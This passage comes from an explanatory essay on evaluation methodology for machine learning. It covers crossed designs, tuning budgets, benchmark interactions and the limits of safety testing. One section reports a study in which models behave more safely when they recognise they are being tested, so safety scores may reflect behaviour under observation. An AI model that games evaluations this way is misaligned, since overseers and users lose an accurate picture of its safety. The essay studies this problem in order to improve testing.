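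Five people recruited mostly through the researchers' own network can't represent the field. If their practice is common, though, outsiders can't examine most of the tests companies use to inform decisions, and the tests they can run go out of date.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it is taking a test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, gave 17 models a set of 313 forbidden requests, each wrapped in a role-play jailbreak, and varied what the models knew about the situation. These are the percentages of safe responses for five of them:

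| Model | No cue | Told about the test | Shown records of earlier tests | Shown the records, but told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 50 | 48 | 21 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 72 | 100 | 99 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 78 | 92 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55 | 100 | 93 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 34 | 7 | 2 |

Telling the models about the test changed which ones looked safe. The tiny Qwen model looked much safer than Mistral Large without this cue, but much less safe with it. Fan and colleagues found that the effect grew with model size and was almost absent in small models.

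They attribute the change to the models recognizing the test, but their own data suggest this is only part of the explanation. The message about the test also described its theme and its measures of success, which effectively hinted at the desired answer. When given records of earlier tests, Mistral Large mentioned being tested in 97% of its reasoning and gave safe responses 92% of the time. When a further message denied that this was a test, mentions fell to 6%, but 72% of responses were still safe. The model may have copied the pattern of its earlier answers or recognized the test without saying so.

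Either way, a safety score mixes behavior in two situations:

*measured safety = p × safety when the model recognizes a test + (1 − p) × safety when it doesn't*

Suppose a model responds safely 95% of the time when it recognizes a prompt as a test and 60% of the time otherwise. If a technique raises the share of test prompts that the model recognizes from 20% to 60% and changes nothing else, the measured score rises from 67% to 81%, but users would see no improvement.

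### AI agents that search for safety techniques

These weaknesses matter more when AI agents do the research, because the agents need a score to optimize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

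This shows that the agents can lower a failure rate once somebody has defined how to measure it. It doesn't show whether they reduced sycophancy in general or only the form in the test. As with a large tuning budget, part of the gain may be luck, which retesting on fresh prompts of the same kind would remove. To show a broader reduction, somebody would have to apply the finished technique, without further adjustment, to a sycophancy test that other people wrote. For example, if the original test counted how often a model accepts a user's wrong answer in arithmetic, the new one might check whether it praises a bad essay.

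A technique that works on small models needs to be tested separately on larger ones, since even a change of model family can undo a gain, as it did for random rewards. Small models also rarely change their behavior when they learn about a test, while a larger model might learn to behave well only when it recognizes the test. Success on small models therefore doesn't show that a technique avoids this problem. The most convincing result would be a technique that keeps its advantage over the same rival methods as the models grow, on tests that the agents never saw.

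### Two labs test each other's models

Letting a competitor do the testing also limits a developer's choices. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published their findings that August. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. Which behavior is safer depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, much as the ranking of CPO depended on the weight given to a violation.

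The exchange resembles the two-lab example of methods A and B, except that each lab brought the tests and its rival supplied some of the models. A lab typically builds its tests while looking for faults in its own models, and then trains those faults away. A rival's model has not had this training, so it may do worse on the test without being less safe overall. The result can still help the rival by revealing a failure that its own tests missed.

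The exercise can't show which safety techniques work. The models differed in their data, size, training and techniques, so a higher score could come from any of these. To test a technique, one lab would have to give the other lab two versions of a model that differ only in that technique.

### Which conclusions are weaker for safety

A lab's own tests sometimes support safety claims less strongly than capability claims, even when the tests are equally well made. Solving a difficult new problem once is good evidence for a capability claim, which is usually that a model can do something. But a safety claim is usually that a model won't do something, and a test can support it only by failing to find an example of the model doing it.

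The number of prompts limits how much a test with no failures can prove. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. That error rate would be excellent for a math model, but 3,000 dangerous answers may be unacceptable.

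The calculation also assumes that later requests resemble the test. Attackers, unlike math problems, adapt to the model's training and look for whatever the test left out. Testing a model on a developer's list of known jailbreaks can show that it resists those jailbreaks, but provides little evidence that it would resist a person who has studied the defence.

Recognizing a test distorts a model's capability and safety scores differently. Fan and colleagues point out that a model can hide an ability but can rarely perform beyond its real ability, whereas it can easily appear safer than it is. A high capability score is therefore hard to fake unless the model has already seen the answers, but a high safety score may show only that the model behaves well when observed.

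A harmful response in a realistic test proves that the model can fail, no matter who ran the test. A lab's report of failures in its own model is therefore more convincing than its report that it found none. Detection of harmful prompts can also be tested much like a capability, by checking the detector's answers against labels, although people may disagree about the labels and attackers may adapt.

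### A proposed limit that each lab measures itself

A current policy debate turns on whether labs can compare their own measurements. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs use perplexity to help set common limits on AI. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, the loss:

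*perplexity = e^loss*

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss (lower is better) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, so the later model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Under the chief scientist's proposal, a lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

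OpenAI has measured this loss on its own internal code, which it kept out of training, so the models can't have memorized it the way Qwen's models had memorized parts of MATH-500. Using private code also lets OpenAI follow its own progress over several years. But Pachocki wants "a metric to compare between model developers", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Private code is badly suited to that, because one lab's code may be more repetitive than another's and so easier to predict. If the same model had a loss of 0.80 on lab A's code and 0.90 on lab B's, a common limit of 0.85 would stop lab A and allow lab B to continue.

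In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he noted that the two companies' figures can't be compared, because each lab measures loss on its own code. He also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't affect the measure. The Rupture Brief gives an example from Kaplan's figures. A limit based on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as equals, because both have a loss of about 0.904, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability.

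Running every lab's model on the same secret text would solve the problem of different code, but not of what happens after pretraining. It would also leave the other half of the proposal, the milestone for monitoring, untested. Loss measures capability, while that milestone is a safety claim, which brings extra difficulties. A lab that wants to continue has a strong reason to find that its monitoring is good enough. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's two recent essays on such limits provides for outside checks. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, so that they can verify its safety practices.

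## How can the effect of a method be separated from the effect of its tests?

An experiment can separate the effect of a method from the effect of its tests by running every method on every suite under the same rules. This is called a crossed design. For example, if OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were all tested on both labs' private code, readers could see how much of the gap in loss came from the models and how much from the code.

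### How to run a crossed design

1. Choose the methods and the suites. Include each method's home suite and at least one suite that is home to none of them.
2. Fix the tasks, the training length and the scoring rule before seeing any results.
3. Put all the methods in one codebase, and check each against its authors' original code on a few tasks.
4. Tune every method on every suite with the same search procedure and the same budget.
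5. Run the chosen settings again with new seeds, and report only these runs.
6. Publish the score of every run, so that other people can recalculate the averages.

The check in step 3 matters because a bug in shared code can hurt one method but not the others. In step 4, equal budgets aren't enough if the search range leaves out one method's good settings. Omi and colleagues tested for this in JumpStart. If a range is too narrow, the best trials should cluster near its edges, but theirs were near an edge hardly more often than trials in general (a median difference of 0.1 percentage points).

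JumpStart comes close to a crossed design. It compares ten existing methods on 57 data sets for continuous control, with the same kind of search for each method. However, its code came from several sources, including two software libraries and the original release of one method. Training length also varied with the type of method, because Omi and colleagues chose lengths at which rewards had stopped rising on a few test data sets.

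### Splitting the variation in scores

Suppose a crossed experiment produces these invented averages, each from ten runs:

| | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 85 | 61 | 46 | 64 |
| Method Q | 69 | 66 | 45 | 60 |
| Method R | 71 | 53 | 44 | 56 |
| Average | 75 | 60 | 45 | 60 |

The score of any single run is a sum of five parts:

*score = overall average + method effect + suite effect + interaction + chance*

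The overall average is 60. Method P averages 4 points above that and suite 1 averages 15 points above it, which predicts a score of 79 for P on suite 1. P's actual average there is 85, so the other 6 points are interaction. Calculating the interaction one cell at a time like this is convenient when there are more than two methods.

To compare the parts, square each effect and average the squares over the nine cells. For chance, suppose that runs of the same method on the same suite have a standard deviation of 6 points, and so a variance of 36:

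| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suite | 150.0 | 70.5% |
| Chance | 36.0 | 16.9% |
| Interaction | 16.0 | 7.5% |
| Method | 10.7 | 5.0% |

The suite effect is by far the largest, but it doesn't bias the comparison in a crossed design because it raises or lowers every method's score equally. It matters only when people compare scores from different suites.

Repeated runs are needed to tell interaction from chance. With ten runs per cell, chance alone would produce an apparent interaction of about 1.3 points in a typical cell, so P's 6-point interaction on suite 1 is probably real. With one run per cell, chance alone would produce about 4 points, and nobody could tell that from a real interaction.

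### What a large interaction means for a claim

Method P beats method R on all three suites, by 14, 8 and 2 points. "P beats R" is therefore a reasonable summary, though the size of the lead depends on the suite.

P leads Q by 16, −5 and 1 points on the three suites. The average of 4 points is correct for these suites but is weak evidence of P's lead on a fourth. If we treat the three suites as a random sample, the standard error of that average is about 6 points, and running more seeds would hardly reduce it. Anyone claiming that P beats Q therefore has to say on which suite.

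Suppose that suite 1 is P's home suite and suite 2 is Q's. On suite 3, which is home to neither, P leads by one point, a difference well within chance. This suggests that each method does better at home and that neither is clearly better elsewhere. Without suite 3, P would lead by 5.5 points on average, and nobody could tell how much of that lead came from P's home advantage being larger than Q's.

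JumpStart has interactions of this kind. For example, IQL had the highest IQM on the MuJoCo robots, although ACT won overall. A crossed design can show such a pattern but not explain it. Finding out whether a method has a fixable flaw or is better suited to other tasks takes another experiment, as the repair of MBPO showed.

### What a rigorous comparison costs

A modest crossed design might have four methods and three suites of 20 tasks each, with one run at each of 50 settings and ten final runs for each method on each task. That is 4 × 60 × (50 + 10) = 14,400 training runs. At five hours per run, one processor would need about eight years.

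Even ten final runs may be too few. Jordan and colleagues, in *Position*, ran eight standard methods about 334,000 times each on 14 small, classic tasks to closely approximate the true results. They then simulated 1,000 smaller studies at each of several sizes. With 100 runs per method and task, the 95% confidence intervals were still 0.15 wide on average, on a scale where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. They also weighted the tasks so that no method could come first just because the weights favored it. With those weights, finding the best method could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one method dominated on every task.

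Many highly cited papers use one, three or five runs. Jordan and colleagues estimate that reliable intervals would require at least 20 to 50 times as much computation. In the example above, increasing the number of final runs from 10 to 100 would raise the total from 14,400 to 36,000.

These figures depend on the methods and tasks. Fewer runs are needed to distinguish methods whose performance differs widely. Adding tasks also reduced the uncertainty, so a suite of 57 games may need fewer runs per game than a suite of 14 tasks. But the simulated studies used methods whose settings were already fixed, so tuning would require additional runs.

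### Cheaper designs

Most labs can't afford the full design. Several cheaper ones each deal with part of the problem:

| Design | What it removes or reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on some tasks and testing on others | Tuning to the test tasks | Effects of the suite and the code, and luck in the choice of tuning tasks |
| One fixed setting across many domains | Separate tuning for each task | Tuning done while choosing the fixed setting, and differences in how labs ran the baselines |
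| Scores at every tuning budget | Hidden differences in budget | Effects of the suite and the code, and earlier tuning |
| Tests chosen in advance | Selecting tasks or measures after seeing results | Tests that suited the method from the start, and unequal tuning |
| Comparison by a neutral group | The developers' stake in the result | The group's inexperience with some methods, and its choice of suites |

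Of these, only a fixed setting across domains requires more than one suite. The others can leave an interaction between method and suite hidden. MBPO would have passed a test on Gym tasks held out from tuning, because those tasks share Gym's rules and reward scales. Castro reports that even holding out tasks in this way has become less common.

Using one hyperparameter setting for all problems can also save computation. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, report that the single-setting procedure took 1,762 processor hours on six small control problems, while tuning separately for each problem, with ten runs per setting, took about 2,208.

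Patterson and colleagues then used the procedure to settle a disagreement about DDPG, a method for continuous control. The original version explores by adding noise that changes smoothly over time, while later versions add independent noise at every step. For each version, they tried 36 settings with three runs each on each of 28 Control Suite tasks, then ran the best setting 30 times per task. This took 3,864 runs per version, compared with the 30,240 needed to run every setting 30 times. They found no meaningful difference, and the smooth noise was ahead on only 10 of the 28 tasks. The result is easy to interpret because the two versions differed only in the noise.

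### One configuration for 150 tasks

The best-known test of fixed settings is *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), which applied DreamerV3 to more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari, robot control and Minecraft. Separate tuning for each task is therefore unlikely to explain its scores. Some settings did vary between benchmarks. The network had 12 million parameters on the two control benchmarks and 200 million elsewhere, and the amount of training per step of new experience differed by a factor of up to 32.

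The baselines are a weaker part of the design. Hafner and colleagues tuned several of PPO's hyperparameters, then ran it themselves, also with one fixed setting. Most of the other baseline scores came from earlier papers, so differences in code and procedure remain. On one control benchmark, they left out two tasks because published baseline scores were not available. On the DMLab mazes, the baselines had ten times as much experience as DreamerV3, which makes DreamerV3's lead more impressive but also means the conditions were very different.

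Minecraft provided a cleaner comparison. Hafner and colleagues tuned two of the baselines, IMPALA and Rainbow, but used DreamerV3's default settings because tuning it would have been too expensive. The reward counts 12 milestones, ending with finding a diamond. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1, IMPALA 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO 5.1. All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond, and none of the baseline runs did. Unequal tuning can't explain DreamerV3's lead, since it favored two of the baselines.

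DreamerV3's developers designed it to work across these domains with fixed settings, so most of the benchmarks aren't independent tests of those settings. Results on a domain the developers had never tried would be better evidence that the settings work in general.

### Showing the whole tuning curve

*Show Your Work* (2019) proposes that researchers plot the expected best score for every tuning budget, from one trial up to the number they ran. Readers can see whether one method leads throughout or only after a long search. The curve can also expose tuning that a paper left out. In one case, it implied that earlier researchers had used about 18 days of processor time on tuning without reporting it. In another, the baselines had received too small a tuning budget.

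Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the original formula for the curve is biased and tends to give values that are too low. Suppose three trials scored 50, 60 and 70, and we want the expected best of two. The original formula in effect draws two scores and allows the same one twice, which gives 64.4. But a lab that runs two trials gets two separate results. Averaging the best score over the three possible pairs gives (60 + 70 + 70)/3, or 66.7, and this estimate is unbiased.

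### Testing explanations instead of ranking methods

Jordan and colleagues go further, arguing that rankings should not be the only evidence for an idea, partly because benchmarking takes so much compute and partly because a ranking can't show why a method did well. They want more "scientific testing", meaning experiments that test how a method works. Among 144 papers with experiments at NeurIPS 2022, a leading conference, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and 35% included a scientific test.

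In Jordan and colleagues' own example, an agent explores four connected rooms with two goals, one 10 steps away and worth 5 points, the other 17 steps away and worth 10. One version of the agent gets a bonus for rare actions, another starts its episodes in places it has seldom visited, and a third does both. The researchers measured how close each agent's learned values came to the best possible values in every part of the rooms, rather than only which agent scored highest. The agents that started in rarely visited places learned good behavior over a larger area, and did about as well as an agent that started anywhere at random. None came close to the best possible values, which raised a new question for research.

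The experiment took little compute, with 100 runs per method in a tiny environment, but its results may not hold in Atari, where an agent can't count its visits to each state. Jordan and colleagues suggest testing separately whether a neural network can estimate novelty well enough.

The clearest findings about PPO's lead and MBPO's failure came from this kind of work. But researchers knew MBPO had a problem only because someone had run it on a second benchmark suite. Jordan and colleagues also still see a use for benchmarks, to check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment.

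Some claims can be supported without ranking methods. In their guide to experiments, Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show that something is possible, from scientific studies, which aim to explain it. DreamerV3 collected diamonds in Minecraft, which is a successful demonstration whatever the baselines scored, but the claim that its design is better than Rainbow's needs a fair comparison.

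### The case for large shared suites

Large shared suites give more stable rankings than small custom experiments, as the random subsets of JumpStart showed. Omi and colleagues also released every trained policy and its score. A lab with a new method can therefore run only that method and compare it with ten well-tuned baselines, so it no longer has an excuse for a weak one. The lab must still match the original data, training and tuning, and it may give its own method extra attention.

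Castro defends the Atari suite, even though agents have long exceeded human scores on it, because reviewers know its games and their quirks. A new benchmark built to test one ability is more likely to favor its makers' ideas. Researchers can also extend a familiar suite, as they have done with Atari by adding continuous joystick control, multiple players and partly hidden screens.

Familiar benchmarks also have drawbacks. In the StarCraft scenarios used to test teams of agents, the best methods were winning nearly every battle on most of the popular maps by 2021, according to Gorsane and colleagues. Researchers can no longer use these maps to tell good methods apart, and the methods may be fitted to them after years of tuning. The sensible compromise is to combine a large shared suite for checking performance, some tasks that nobody has used for development, and small experiments for finding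 causes.

### Describing what a benchmark tests

Testing a method on more benchmark suites shows where it wins, but not what the suites it wins on have in common. Voelcker and colleagues argue that labels such as "legged robot" or "visual observation" are too vague to identify this, since two robots called Hopper gave opposite results. They want researchers to describe benchmarks by quantities that anyone can measure on any suite.

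Their main example is the effective horizon, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2023. Roughly, it is how many steps ahead a program must search to find the best next action if it evaluates positions by playing randomly from them. A game where random play soon reveals the better move has a short effective horizon. Montezuma's Revenge should have a long one, because random play almost never earns a reward.

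A measure like the effective horizon would have helped in the dispute over exploration bonuses, where several games that were hard for DQN were no longer hard for Rainbow. The effective horizon depends on the game and random play, not on the currently popular learning method. If method P's lead over Q grew steadily with the effective horizon, this interaction between method and game would become a prediction that other labs could test on new games.

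No single number will be enough to describe a test. Voelcker and colleagues warn that such quantities can be entangled, since a game that looks hard to explore may actually have images that are hard to interpret. They admit that they don't know how to define useful properties in general. A description of the Hopper would need to include at least the reward scale, the joints and what happens after a fall.

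### Did researchers adopt better standards?

Research on cooperating agents offers a partial answer, because one group proposed an evaluation standard and later reviewed the field again. Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022. About a third gave no measure of uncertainty, and more than a quarter did not specify how they combined their results. Many used only one benchmark suite. Roughly 40% of the 2021 papers did not test which parts of the new method mattered by removing them, but this was an improvement on earlier years.

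Their protocol sets these defaults:

- Train each method for 2 million steps, with ten independent runs.
- Test it on 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps, and test the best policy from each run on 320 episodes at the end.
- Give every baseline the same computing budget for tuning.
- Report the IQM with a bootstrap confidence interval, every hyperparameter and the raw data.

They also asked the designers of each benchmark suite to specify a minimum set of tasks, so that authors can't choose tasks after seeing their results.

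The protocol normalizes each score by the worst and best results among the methods compared, which makes it harder to compare results between papers. If two methods earn 10 and 15 points, their normalized scores are 0 and 1. Adding a third method that earns no points raises the first method's score from 0 to 0.67, although its play hasn't changed. Normalizing by the results of fixed reference policies would avoid this.

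*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) extended the review with 29 papers from April to December 2022. The share of papers with no measure of uncertainty was 31%, compared with 33.8% before. The share that reported the number of evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022. Published scores for QMIX still differed widely on all but the easy scenarios. More encouragingly, researchers had begun to drop the easy scenarios, which newer methods solve trivially.

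These figures can't show whether the protocol worked. It appeared in September 2022, by which time the experiments for many of the 29 papers were probably finished. With so few papers, a change from 33.8% to 31% is also negligible. Singh and colleagues include four of the protocol's six authors, so an outside audit of papers from 2024 or later would be more useful. Labs elsewhere in reinforcement learning adopted the bootstrap but not larger numbers of runs, probably because extra runs take far more computing than calculating an interval.

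### Questions to ask about a reported gain

- Who made the tests, and did the method also win on a suite that neither its developers nor a rival's had used?
- Did the researchers run the baseline themselves in the same code, or copy its score from another paper?
- How many settings did they try for each method, and is the new method ahead at every budget?
- Do the reported scores come from new runs, or from the runs used to choose the settings?
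- Did they fix the tasks, training length and scoring rule before they saw the results?
- Is the gain large compared with the differences between runs and between tasks, and does it survive without the best task?
- What happens when the baseline gets every other improvement in the new method's code?
- If the claim is that something bad no longer happens, did it happen often to the baseline under the same test?
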